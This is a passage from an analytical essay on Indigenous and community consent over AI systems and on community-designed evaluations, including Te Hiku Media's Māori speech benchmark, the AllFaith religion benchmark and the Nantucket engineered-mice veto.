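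That modest gain ended on October 16, 2026, when the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that the Declaration doesn't automatically prevail over inconsistent Canadian law (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). Parliament has to resolve such conflicts together with Indigenous peoples, and until it does, the regulator may follow the existing law on consultation. The ruling concerned whether the Declaration adds to the regulator's duties, so it didn't settle what consent means. In 2025, British Columbia's appeal court held that the Declaration has immediate legal effect in that province, but the Supreme Court of Canada has allowed the province to appeal. For now, a community that wants a veto over an AI advisor would be unwise to rely on the Declaration in a Canadian court.

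Another argument is that the word "veto" doesn't apply at all. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Distinguishing consent from veto in an era of reconciliation* points out that Canada's federal and provincial governments often both have to agree before a project can proceed, and nobody calls that a veto. An Indigenous government that withholds consent is likewise one government declining to agree.

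The project stops either way, but who has to justify themselves depends on whether the developer needed permission to use the material. If a developer never had a right to use a community's recordings, the community can refuse without giving reasons, much as a homeowner can refuse to sell. If the developer worked from books that anyone can buy, it is free by default to release the advisor, and a community that wants to stop it should give some explanation. Most advisors mix the two kinds of material, so it would help to settle early which parts needed permission.

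### Indigenous guidance on AI

Sapignoli and Hudson report that the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2026 meeting in Mexico City focused on AI. The alliance's 2025 communiqué, *CARE Directs Us Home*, calls CARE a minimum standard. Where a people has its own data rules, those come first, and peoples without such rules can use CARE as a framework. A developer working with a First Nation in Canada should therefore begin with that Nation's protocols and OCAP. This order of priority also seems to rule out a single "CARE-compliant" test for every Indigenous language.

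The alliance also wants people to apply CARE to existing data. This matters for language tools because they often depend on recordings made long before chatbots existed.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, published in June 2026, gives more concrete advice. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, a US nonprofit, wrote it with Aidan Pine, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council. They argue that community collaborators must own the data and models entirely. They also say that companies should obtain consent throughout a project, including again before they deploy or distribute a model, and should not release a model openly without clear consent from a community language authority.

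The guidance also lists ten questions for communities to ask technology companies, several of them about testing. These include whether qualified speakers review a model before release, and how the company knows that those speakers have a mandate to verify information that belongs to their community. The list also covers who weighs the benefits against the risks, and what would stop the release of a model that performs badly. However, a company can answer all ten questions without changing its practices.

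Its main example is Meta, which built text-to-speech models for four Indigenous languages in Canada. Meta took the recordings from Faith Comes By Hearing, an audio supplier, apparently against the supplier's terms, and released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. Meta's researchers reported that they hadn't consulted speakers or communities before the release. The models came with an open license, so others can build on them.

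Pine and the two organizations also warn that companies may demonstrate a tool in English when its quality in an Indigenous language is far lower. This matters for the "informed" part of free, prior and informed consent, because a community can't know how often a tool will invent words in its language until somebody has tested it in that language. Consent to a pilot therefore can't count as consent to release the tool.

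Ownership goes further than a veto, because an owner can also change a model or switch it off. It also costs more, because the community has to pay for hosting and repairs or find someone who will. If the advisor runs on a large company's general model, the community can own the documents, the instructions and any further training, but the company will almost certainly still own the general model and may replace it.

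A September article in the UN Chronicle, the United Nations' magazine, calls for consent throughout "AI design, deployment, evaluation and revision" (United Nations, 2026). It argues that Indigenous people should be more than "consultees" or "validators" and should join the bodies that set standards, audit systems and decide which kinds of AI are acceptable. On a standards body, they would help write the tests rather than only check answers against tests written by others, as validators do. The article is an opinion piece, and a note says its views aren't necessarily those of the United Nations, so developers shouldn't cite it as UN policy.

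### Where the principles run out

CARE has no enforcement mechanism, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance itself calls it high-level guidance. A funder can enforce it by making it a condition of a grant, an archive by refusing access, and a community by attaching a licence to its data, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media does. These measures work only on developers who need the money, the access or the data. Meta already had recordings from a third party whose terms it apparently disregarded, so a set of principles was unlikely to stop it.

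The problem is harder when a model rests on data no community controls. Internet text about a people can come from missionaries, tourists and anthropologists. Some of it may count as Indigenous data under CARE's broad definition, but no one can withdraw it from a model already trained on it. Refusing to supply more data can backfire, because the model will go on answering questions about the people from outsiders' accounts alone. In such cases, control over data gives a community little control over release. E1 is more useful here because it depends on whom the data relate to, not who holds them. It supports a community's role in judging the model's answers even when the community supplied none of the text.

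Some institutions want to apply CARE more widely. UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes CARE's emphasis on benefit, responsibility and control as relevant to any research with human participants, especially marginalized groups. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's communiqué notes interest beyond Indigenous settings and cites work on Europe's Roma and on communities in wartime. But CARE's principle of "authority to control" rests on a people's right to govern itself. Churches, patient groups and trades don't have that right, and treating them as if they did would make self-determination look like just another stakeholder preference.

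E1's rule against stigmatizing portrayals makes sense for peoples whom outsiders have long studied and governed, but a powerful church could use it to mark accurate answers about abuse by its clergy as harmful. The church's stronger claims come from its authority over its own teaching and any copyright it holds in recent documents, neither of which depends on CARE.

E1 applies much better to patients. By CARE's reasoning, people such as Sharon Maxwell would help judge a chatbot like Tessa, and under R2 the developer should also pay and train them. Control over medical records is different because each patient can normally decide about their own.

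The case for giving a trade a role in testing rests mostly on its expertise. Electricians know which wrong answers could start a fire, so they should help write the questions for an advisor on wiring and score its answers. If they could also block the advisor's release, they might do so to protect their fees, while bad advice would mostly endanger the people living in the house.

All of these groups can also rely on possession, because it doesn't depend on a special right. A patients' forum with private archives or a union with unpublished training manuals can keep the material on its own server and let a developer use it only on agreed terms, which can include giving the group a say in the tests. This gives the group some leverage, which it could lose if someone leaks a copy or the developer finds a substitute.

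## How tests designed by a community change the verdict on a model

A test written by speakers of a language, rather than translated from English, can reverse a judgment about which version of a model is better. The most detailed case comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, whose staff built a model that turns spoken Māori into text. A standard test for such models contained a lot of bad Māori. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), Duncan, Leoni and colleagues describe its faults and the test they made to replace it.

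### Word error rate

Developers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate. A person writes a correct transcript of a recording (the reference), and software counts the fewest changes that would turn the model's transcript into it. The change can be a substitution (S), where the model wrote the wrong word, a deletion (D), where it left a word out, or an insertion (I), where it added one. With N words in the reference,

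word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Two errors in a 20-word sentence give an error rate of 10%. Every error counts the same, whether readers would barely notice it or it makes the sentence meaningless. The formula also assumes that the reference is right, so if the reference contains a mistake, a model that writes the correct word gets a worse score.

### The Māori part of FLEURS

FLEURS is a set of recordings that researchers use to compare speech models across many languages. Its sentences come from an earlier translation test, FLoRes-101, for which professional translators put 3,001 sentences from Wikipedia into 101 languages.

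Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori sentences as they would a student's work and found errors typical of beginners and intermediate learners. To describe heavy traffic, the translator used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Many words had a macron (the line over a long vowel) where none belongs. Only four sentences mentioned Māori people, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The style was formal and nothing like everyday conversation.

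The recordings added more errors. There seem to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly, and they sometimes misread their sentences. In a 15-word passage that Duncan and colleagues quote, the speaker gets five words wrong. A model that transcribed the speech exactly would have a 33% error rate on the passage, while one that predicted the intended sentence would score perfectly.

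### How Te Hiku built Te Taumata

Te Hiku had decades of recordings, including interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. For its own test, Te Taumata, one person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert checked the transcript. Written guidelines covered spelling, numbers and where to divide the speech into utterances. The guidelines on dividing speech mattered because older speakers talk slowly, and software can wrongly end a sentence at a pause.

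| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori part) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

The comparison makes Te Taumata look slightly better than it should, because eight of its 37 speakers are there to represent New Zealand English. The team included them because Māori speakers often switch between the two languages, and speech software trained on other kinds of English doesn't suit the local accent.

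Te Taumata has separate parts for different kinds of speech, and the team gives the most weight to one called Native Sound. It has only four speakers, all born before 1930, who learned Māori in homes where English had little influence. Other parts cover younger native speakers, people who learned Māori later in life, and bilingual conversation. Younger speakers and learners are the most likely users of the software, so a company that wanted to please most of its users would probably have given their speech the most weight. Te Hiku wanted learners to aspire to the older generation's speech. Data could not have settled how to weight the parts, and that choice was arguably the community's main contribution to the measurement.

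By 2024 the model's word error rate had fallen from 27% in the first version to 10%. But as the model improved on Native Sound, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. It also lost a little accuracy on younger native speakers and on bilingual conversation, which the team accepted because native speech was the priority. A developer who relied on FLEURS would have concluded that the model was getting worse, and might have gone back to an earlier version.

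Duncan and colleagues suggest that the FLEURS score fell because FLEURS has no speech like the older generation's. Errors in the FLEURS transcripts could also have contributed, since the output of a model that is better at Māori would differ from them more often. Or the model may actually have got worse at formal sentences read aloud. Someone could investigate by correcting the transcripts and scoring the old and new versions of the model again.

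The drop to 10% doesn't prove that a better test produces a better model, because the team also changed the model's architecture and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, 2024). Te Taumata helped the team see which changes worked for the speakers it cared about most.

Duncan and colleagues acknowledge gaps in dialect and gender. Te Taumata favors the Māori spoken in the far north, and they plan to add other dialects. Men outnumber women 23 to 14 overall and ten to three in the bilingual part, because the best recordings of people switching languages came from community gatherings, where men do most of the speaking. So if the model works less well for women who mix the languages, the test might not show it.

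### A better score that didn't lead to release

Te Hiku doesn't release a model based on its error rate alone. Three or four data scientists and engineers study the numbers, two or three language specialists read the transcripts, and then they all meet. Leoni and colleagues describe a model that lost text whenever a new person began to speak. The next version mostly fixed this and had a lower error rate, but the specialists noticed that it could no longer handle the local dialect.

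Native speakers in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*, though the spelling doesn't change. Earlier versions of the model had handled this well, but the new one sometimes transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two short words that can begin a sentence. Under the formula, *haka mua* counts as two errors (a substitution and an insertion) and *ko* for *kua* counts as one. Correct transcriptions of a few ordinary words elsewhere can offset either mistake.

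The specialists would have released a model that confused *ko* and *kua*, since the sentence was still grammatical, but not one that failed on the way local people speak. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had weakened the link between the *h* sound and the *wh* spelling. It added about 90 hours of Māori with more regional variety and over 500 hours of artificial bilingual speech. This fixed the dialect problem well enough for the specialists to approve the model, and the error rate fell further.

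Te Hiku could hold the model back because it owned the model. A community that tests another developer's system needs some power over the release as well as the tests.

### Rubrics for images of cultural objects

A generated image has no reference transcript to be compared with, so someone has to decide what makes it good. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, researchers held hour-long online workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects that matter to its community, such as a guide cane or the long racing boats of Kerala. Participants considered 10 to 16 images of each object, with descriptions for those who couldn't see them, and said which images could represent the object to the public. They then listed what a good image needs.

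The researchers turned these answers into rubrics, short lists of yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet every criterion to pass. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics. Its rubric for a Kerala sari was much like the community's. But its rubric for a braille notetaker required a "display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person, and its rubric for a South Indian drum left out the black disc on the drumhead, which is necessary for the drum's tone.

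A researcher applied the community rubrics to 50 new images of each object from five image generators. Images of the guide cane passed most often, at 40%. The pass rates for four other objects were between 8% and 18%, and no images of the racing boat passed.

GPT-4o then applied the same rubrics and agreed with the researcher on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object. But the researcher had rejected most of the images, so a judge that rejected every image would have agreed at least as often on five of the six objects. GPT-4o was usually too lenient, and it passed 17% of the boat images. On whether an image showed a valid arrangement of braille dots, it agreed with the researcher only 39% of the time. A newer model might do better, but a developer who uses an AI to score with a community's rubric should first check its scores on each criterion against human judgments.

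The researchers call their method consultation because they ran one-time workshops and made the final decisions themselves. They left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape on it.

### Scorers trained on one community's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt to evaluate images without checklists. Three disability organizations, two in Kenya and one in the US, had each collected 400 photographs showing how their members wanted to appear. A Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of blind students and blind people with careers, because many Kenyans think educating blind children is pointless. A designated leader from each organization rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, with a target of 300 images per leader. The researchers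 then trained a separate model, or scorer, to predict each leader's ratings.

They compared the scorers with the leaders on 90 to 120 new images per organization, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The scorers reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. Leaving ties aside, 0.50 means the scorer and the leader ordered three out of four pairs of images the same way. The best existing metric overall reached 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the scorers' advantage over this metric wasn't statistically significant for any of the organizations, so the paper's claim that they align "significantly better" than widely used metrics is too broad.

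The scorers were more clearly useful as filters. They let through 20% to 50% of the images the leaders had rated bad, while the same model without the training let through at least 95%. They also kept most of the good images.

The researchers used one rater per organization, reasoning that each leader had already built agreement among the members. But when the leader of the Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments gave repeat ratings, their agreement with the first ones was only 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A scorer can't learn to reproduce this leader's judgments reliably when the leader's own ratings vary this much.

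### What teachers in Hawaiʻi wanted to check

A community may also want a tester to look for something that developers don't usually measure. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu. Hawaiʻi's public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and about 40% of the participants had used AI for related tasks. The educators looked at real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini and then designed tools for catching bad ones.

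One output was a math puzzle about friends picking pineapples. An accuracy test could have caught the error in its numbers, which had one friend picking 4.8 pineapples. But some teachers objected to the fruit itself, partly because of its association with the colonization of Hawaiʻi, and would have preferred a puzzle about taro. Correcting the numbers would not have met that objection. Teachers in another workshop wanted a tool that shows who wrote a source and who taught the author. Hawaiian stories and proverbs vary with the practitioner, so there is often no single correct version to check an answer against. These teachers decide whether to trust a version by its lineage, but an ordinary citation check would confirm only that the source exists.

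Zhao and colleagues produced sketches and a proposed design but no scores, so their study can't show that such a tool would change the verdict on a model. It does show how much depends on which community members take part. When teachers in one workshop saw a faulty AI image of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, they said they had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected such outputs outright and expected newcomers from the mainland to use them "without thinking twice". The workshops also disagreed about who should run the tool. One favored state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

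### The AllFaith Benchmark

Researchers from four religious universities released the AllFaith Benchmark in May 2026. It measures whether general AI models mention religion when people ask about matters such as grief, marriage or guilt. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) started with 837,989 real ChatGPT conversations, from which software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions. Two AI models, one after the other, were told to keep only questions that didn't mention religion but whose answers would probably be incomplete without it. This left about 1,100 questions, from which the researchers picked 205. Partner groups supplied another 138, including 60 from Latter-day Saint materials.

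The researchers then surveyed 1,125 US adults. Each rated ten of the 343 questions from 1 to 5 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The average rating was around 3, or "maybe". The instructions described a conversation between two ordinary people, so the ratings don't necessarily show what people want from an AI.

For the final benchmark, Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between these expectations and the models' behavior, and put them to 27 models. Another AI model judged the answers. Any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader earned full credit, yet the average score was only about 8%. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that, depending on the topic, people expected religion to come up 45% to 59% of the time, and models mentioned it 5% to 16% of the time.

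Some gap probably exists, but its size partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. If a teacher keeps only the exam questions that a class got wrong, the class's average on those questions is a poor measure of what it knows. The 150 questions are a useful collection of possible omissions, but they can't measure how often models leave religion out of ordinary advice.

The paper's abstract also says that models bring up religion less readily on practical matters such as grief than on abstract questions, but grief had the highest rate of any topic in Axios' figures, and part of the paper's own analysis is consistent with those figures. The paper presents two sample answers as having no religious content, but one of them suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", which looks like a reference to a religious leader.

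A companion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), asked 20 models for their thoughts on converting in each direction between every pair of 14 religions and worldviews. An AI judge scored how encouraging each answer was. On average, models were more encouraging about joining than leaving Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism. The reverse was true for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, because models may be responding to real differences, such as how much commitment a religion demands or whether it accepts converts.

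Wingate and colleagues wrote that they didn't interpret their results as evidence of anti-religious bias, but the universities' publicity was less careful. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) describes the conversion results as "clear and consistent biases", and Brigham Young University announced in a headline that all major AI models "ignore faith".

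### Do these researchers count as the communities?

The four universities belong to the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). Deseret News (2026) lists Baylor as Baptist, Brigham Young as Latter-day Saint and Notre Dame as Catholic, and Yeshiva is Jewish. Their scholars know their traditions well, and many presumably belong to them. That qualifies them to be consulted, but a professor at Notre Dame has no authority to approve a chatbot for Catholics, and Baptists didn't elect Baylor's ethicists to speak for them. CEFE-AI (2026) says it isn't an arbiter of a "single truth", which suggests that it doesn't claim such authority.

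The test also drew unequally on the four traditions. Of the 41 questions in the final benchmark that didn't come from ChatGPT conversations, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, seven from Baylor, five from Jewish groups and three from Notre Dame. Everyone who wrote the conversion study works at Brigham Young or at the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which also helped to fund the benchmark. The consortium has no Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or Sikh university, and no organization of Jehovah's Witnesses, who fared worst in the conversion study.

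AllFaith is therefore a test made by religious scholars with some help from their communities, and a developer who cited a good score as the approval of "people of faith" would be misleading readers. The score would mean even less for a specialized advisor. Magisterium AI, the Catholic chatbot, would probably score close to 100% however bad its theology was, because almost any answer it gave would mention religion.

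### Objections to community-made tests

Community members who design a test usually care how it turns out. Te Hiku built both the model and the test, drawing on the same archive, which could favor its model over a competitor's. Developers have the same conflict of interest, often with more money at stake. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the funding stayed secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a strong score on those problems. Developers' tests aren't a neutral alternative, though that doesn't make a community's judges impartial. Judges of either kind are more credible if they fix the pass mark before they see any results and score answers without knowing which model wrote them. Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private to protect its community's control of the language, so outsiders can't easily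 check its scores, though it shares tools and benchmarks with others who work on Māori speech recognition.

One person who knows the subject can find a dangerous answer, as Sharon Maxwell did with the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, but estimating what a whole community prefers takes many more people. Even if all nine participants from Tamil Nadu had agreed on a criterion, many of the state's residents could disagree with it. If 28% did, a random sample of nine, which this wasn't, would still be unanimous about one time in twenty.

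A test with thousands of questions can also get many of them from one person. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, and traced 117 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded to a single contributor. The paper's conclusion that every question in SimpleQA requires English-language archives is too strong, because the paper gave each question the middle score on its own scale, which means that alternatives exist.

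Members of a community disagree with each other, and a single score hides their disagreement. In the rubric workshops, participants disagreed about 33% of the images. The researchers dropped the contested criteria, which is reasonable when judging whether an image depicts a cane accurately. For a religious advisor, the contested questions often matter most, and a test without them would favor whatever the majority takes for granted. Te Taumata's separate scores are a better model. If the team had published only an average, nobody could have seen that the gains for elders came with losses for younger speakers, and younger speakers would have had no basis for objecting. A test of an Islamic advisor could report a separate score for each school of law.

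The objection that I would expect developers to press hardest is that communities will reward flattery.

 

A community could fail a model for an answer that is true but unwelcome, or pass one for saying what members like to hear. Some of these studies measure preference on purpose. Blind participants preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, although many notetakers have ordinary keyboards, because they wanted the public to see braille in use. That preference is reasonable for an illustration but would be a bad rule for an advisor that helps someone choose a notetaker.

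AllFaith has a clearer example. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 gave the scientific estimate of about 13.8 billion years and explained the evidence. Wingate and colleagues present this as an omission because the answer didn't mention creation narratives or the views of creationists. Many users would find the answer complete, and a developer who trained a model to score well on this question would make the answer worse for them. In a similar case from the conversion study, a simulated Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and the psychological harm of leaving. A model could treat all religions more evenly by omitting such warnings, but if the warnings are accurate, the user would be less well informed.

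Testers can reduce this problem by scoring accuracy and preference separately. Members of a tradition would decide whether an answer states their teaching correctly and treats them with respect, while historians, doctors or other specialists would check claims that don't depend on the tradition. The test should also include questions whose accurate answers members may dislike, such as one about a church's record on abuse. An advisor that gets those questions wrong should fail, even if it pleases every panel member.

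## Technology pilots in which a community held the decision

Good test questions do little for a community if the developer can ignore the results. In three documented projects, the people running the work gave a community the final decision or promised to: a plan to release engineered mice on two American islands, a Māori radio station's speech tools, and a synthetic voice for one Māori dialect. In two other cases, a balloon experiment in Sweden and a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, groups objected but had no formal veto. The cases differ in how much formal power the community had, when it got that power, what it changed, and how the project ended.

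### Mice Against Ticks

Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, off the coast of Massachusetts, have some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States. Ticks pick up the bacterium that causes the disease by feeding on infected animals, often white-footed mice, and can then pass it to people. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, proposed engineering white-footed mice to inherit antibodies against the bacterium, so that fewer ticks would become infected.

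Esvelt's team took the idea to the islands before starting any experiments. Buchthal, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Mice Against Ticks*, the team's own account, describe a workshop at MIT in December 2015 with island representatives, ecologists and regulators, followed by three presentations in June and July 2016. About 30 people attended the one on Nantucket. On Martha's Vineyard, the team spoke to health officials from the island's six towns and then to about 100 residents and visitors at a library. It offered them choices on three matters:

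- **What the mice would resist:** the Lyme bacterium, the ticks themselves, or both. Resistance to ticks might also block the other diseases that ticks carry.
- **Where the added DNA would come from:** only white-footed mice, or other species too. Known antibodies from house mice and humans would have sped up the work.
- **How the new genes would spread:** through the release of a large number of engineered mice, or through a local gene drive and far fewer mice.

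Normally, an animal passes on each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so a gene can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the animals survive. The team told residents in advance that it would not build a self-propagating drive under any circumstances, because such a drive would probably spread to the mainland and to every other population of the species. It offered to work on a "daisy drive", which is designed to stay local, but warned that the method was still theoretical.

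A show of hands indicated strong support for protecting the mice against both Lyme disease and ticks. The team didn't hold one on the source of the DNA, and Buchthal and colleagues report only that discussions after the meetings "suggested a smaller majority" preferred native mouse DNA if possible. This preference ruled out a gene drive, which would have required foreign genes. A year later, in WBUR's *One Step Closer To Making Mice That Fight Lyme, Scientists Ask Nantucket*, Esvelt described the preference more firmly, as what most people wanted. The residents' most important design decision therefore rests on the team's impression of informal conversations with some of the roughly 130 people at two meetings, not all of whom lived on the islands.

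The scientists didn't share the intuition that they thought explained the residents' preference. At meetings they often asked who had eaten beef in the past month, then said that a quarter of the cow genome came from snakes, to show that DNA moves between distant species. But they told residents that it was their environment and their decision, whatever their reasons. The scientists' willingness to defer despite disagreeing is better evidence of the residents' influence than the number of meetings, because a developer who follows only advice it already agrees with isn't sharing power.

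The choice also had drawbacks. Without a drive, Esvelt told WBUR, the team might have to release up to 100,000 mice on Nantucket at the end of winter, when about 50,000 wild mice are alive. If every released mouse carried two copies of the protective gene and bred as successfully as a wild one, two thirds of the gene copies in the population would be protective. With random mating, (1/3)², or about 11%, of the next generation would inherit no protective copy, and the other 89% would have at least one. This is optimistic, because laboratory-bred mice may not do so well outdoors. The team also expects the trait to fade over decades, since it doesn't help mice reproduce.

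### A promise to walk away

The islands' veto is a promise by the researchers rather than a legal right. WBUR reported in August 2017 that residents could stop the whole project, and Esvelt said the team was "committed to walking away if the community ever says no". He thought a refusal might even be useful, because the public could see scientists accept it. Malcolm MacNab, who chaired Nantucket's Board of Health, expected the island's Town Meeting, where voters decide local matters, to vote before any release. Local, state and federal regulators would also have to vet the plan, according to an extract from a Boston Globe article, MIT Media Lab's *In an effort to curb Lyme disease, scientists hope to release thousands*.

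It isn't clear what would count as a community's refusal. Nantucket has a single local government, but Martha's Vineyard has six towns, and mice released in five of them would soon reach the sixth even if it refused. In summer, visitors and seasonal residents increase the islands' population about tenfold. They can catch Lyme disease there but can't vote on local matters unless they become permanent residents. Buchthal and colleagues say that the team wants to work with existing local institutions, but otherwise set aside questions of project governance.

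The researchers would leave the decision to a community because they see whether and how to alter a shared environment as questions of "civic governance rather than informed consent". Informed consent works when each person can refuse on their own behalf, as a patient can refuse a drug, but nobody on Nantucket could opt out of living among engineered mice. If the project needed everyone's consent, one resident could deny the protection to all the others, and if it didn't, asking each resident would be a formality. The paper therefore compares the finished mice to public health measures such as iodine supplementation, and the research to planning infrastructure, where early decisions determine most of what follows.

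The comparison with infrastructure also supports involving residents early. By the time a team has a working mouse, it has already chosen the antibodies, the DNA and probably the method of release, and residents can only accept or reject the package. In MIT Media Lab's *Scientists focus on genetically engineering mice to cut Lyme disease transmission* (2025), Esvelt says that people who can't easily opt out need a voice early enough to influence the technology's direction.

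The argument seems right about consent, but a resident who objects to genetic engineering on principle could lose the vote and then have to live with the result. Democracies accept this for roads and water treatment partly because the losers can go to court, claim compensation or vote the officials out. A show of hands in a library offers none of these protections, whereas a Town Meeting vote at least follows established rules.

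For AI advisors, the argument applies best to people who can't opt out because a system affects them even though they don't use it, such as tenants whose landlord uses it or speakers of a language it might change.

### Ten years without a release

In 2017, Esvelt guessed that a release on Nantucket was at least six or seven years away. The team kept returning to the islands, apart from a quieter period during the pandemic, and had held more than ten public meetings by September 2025. In October 2024, the team told Nantucket's Select Board that it had produced its first Lyme-resistant laboratory mouse (Graziadei, 2024, *Proposal For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket*).

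*Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention* (Buchthal, Chory and colleagues, April 2026) gives the details of the experiments, which used ordinary house mice. In the first version, antibody levels varied widely and the mice showed no statistically significant protection. The second version produced at least a thousand times as much antibody, and the mice passed the trait on reliably. The researchers exposed these mice to infected ticks and then let uninfected ticks feed on them. Eighty percent of the engineered mice passed on no infection, and one copy of the gene was enough to protect them. The team can now edit the genes of white-footed mice too, but it hasn't yet given them the antibody.

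The first version used the mouse's own genetic switch for albumin, a common blood protein. The team had preferred that switch in 2019. The second version used a much stronger switch called CAG, which combines DNA from a virus, a chicken and a rabbit. That mix doesn't matter in a laboratory house mouse, but using CAG in white-footed mice would go against what the islanders asked for. In October 2024 Esvelt was still telling residents that the released mice would carry antibodies from white-footed mice. If native DNA works poorly, the team will have to ask the islanders whether they would accept something else, which would be the first hard test of the arrangement.

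Residents have also had a chance to shape the field trial. The plan is to release resistant mice on one or more small, mostly uninhabited islands, release the same number of ordinary mice elsewhere, and leave another island alone for comparison. Independent experts are supposed to analyze the results. At the Select Board meeting, Esvelt asked residents what they wanted the trial to examine, and several raised the effects on hawks and other predators of mice. According to the 2019 paper, islanders had already identified possible ecological effects that the researchers hadn't anticipated.

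Unlike landowners under the Northern Territory's mining law, Nantucket residents would decide after seeing the results of a test on another island. Those results might not fully apply to Nantucket, since a small uninhabited island may have fewer predators and no people for the ticks to bite. The owners of the trial islands would have to agree before the test, and the team has approached several.

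It is unclear when the trial will start. Deliberately releasing genetically modified mammals has no clear regulatory precedent, and Vineyard Gazette's *Scientists Make Leap in Creating Lyme Resistant Mice* reports that federal regulators would probably need a new permitting process. Sam Telford, the team's tick specialist, called the project "something for our children's children". In June 2026, Fox LA's *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* still described the researchers as exploring the idea.

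The residents have therefore never had to use their veto, and technical problems rather than opposition explain most of the delay. But they could presumably reject an unproven measure, since they have turned down a proven one for decades. By 2019 Telford had worked on tick-borne disease with Nantucket for 30 years and with Martha's Vineyard for 20 without persuading either to commit to any intervention. Reducing the number of deer, on which adult ticks feed, has worked in other isolated places, but hunting laws, private land, dislike of firearms and affection for deer make it difficult.

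### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media, whose Te Taumata test changed its view of its speech model, developed that model itself and so didn't need an outside developer to promise it a veto. The station belongs collectively to five Māori tribes (iwi) of New Zealand's far north. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) traces its technical work to a meeting on May 30, 2013, where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that put the station on a digital path and confirmed its purpose of passing on the Māori spoken in their region. The station digitized thousands of hours of recordings but found transcribing them by hand too slow. It won funding to teach computers the language in 2018, five years after the community had settled the purpose of the work.

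Te Hiku protects the recordings and the tools built from them under a kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and includes obligations to ancestors and descendants as well as to living people. Under the licence, Te Hiku holds the data as a guardian rather than an owner, and manages both the data and requests for access according to Māori custom. Any use must respect the people the data came from, and any benefit must return to them. Te Hiku doesn't release Māori data openly, so anyone who wants the data or the tools has to ask.

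An ordinary open-source licence, by contrast, gives everyone permission in advance, and a company that meets the conditions never has to speak to the people who made the software. Te Hiku recognizes the value of open source but argues that most Indigenous people lack the money and computing power to benefit from it. If the station published its recordings, large firms would be the first to profit from them.

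Accounts of what the licence forbids vary. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025), it prohibits using the tools for discrimination, surveillance or tracking, and contributors keep ownership of their data. IEEE Spectrum's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) describes it as allowing use only for the benefit of Māori. These descriptions are compatible, but a tool that reports a Māori speaker's location to a hospital could benefit Māori and still be prohibited as tracking. Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress that will "evolve as we see fit". This lets the guardians respond to unforeseen uses, but makes it hard for an outside developer to know in advance what Te Hiku will permit.

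The licence has also allowed some uses. In July 2023, Te Puni Kōkiri (2023), the government's Māori development ministry, announced that it was supporting Te Hiku and the TalkLink Trust in work on a synthetic Māori voice for devices that help people with speech difficulties communicate. Geneva Hakaraia-Tino, who has ties to one of the five tribes, led the project. Te Hiku's speech recognition tool has also reached users. It transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82% accuracy.

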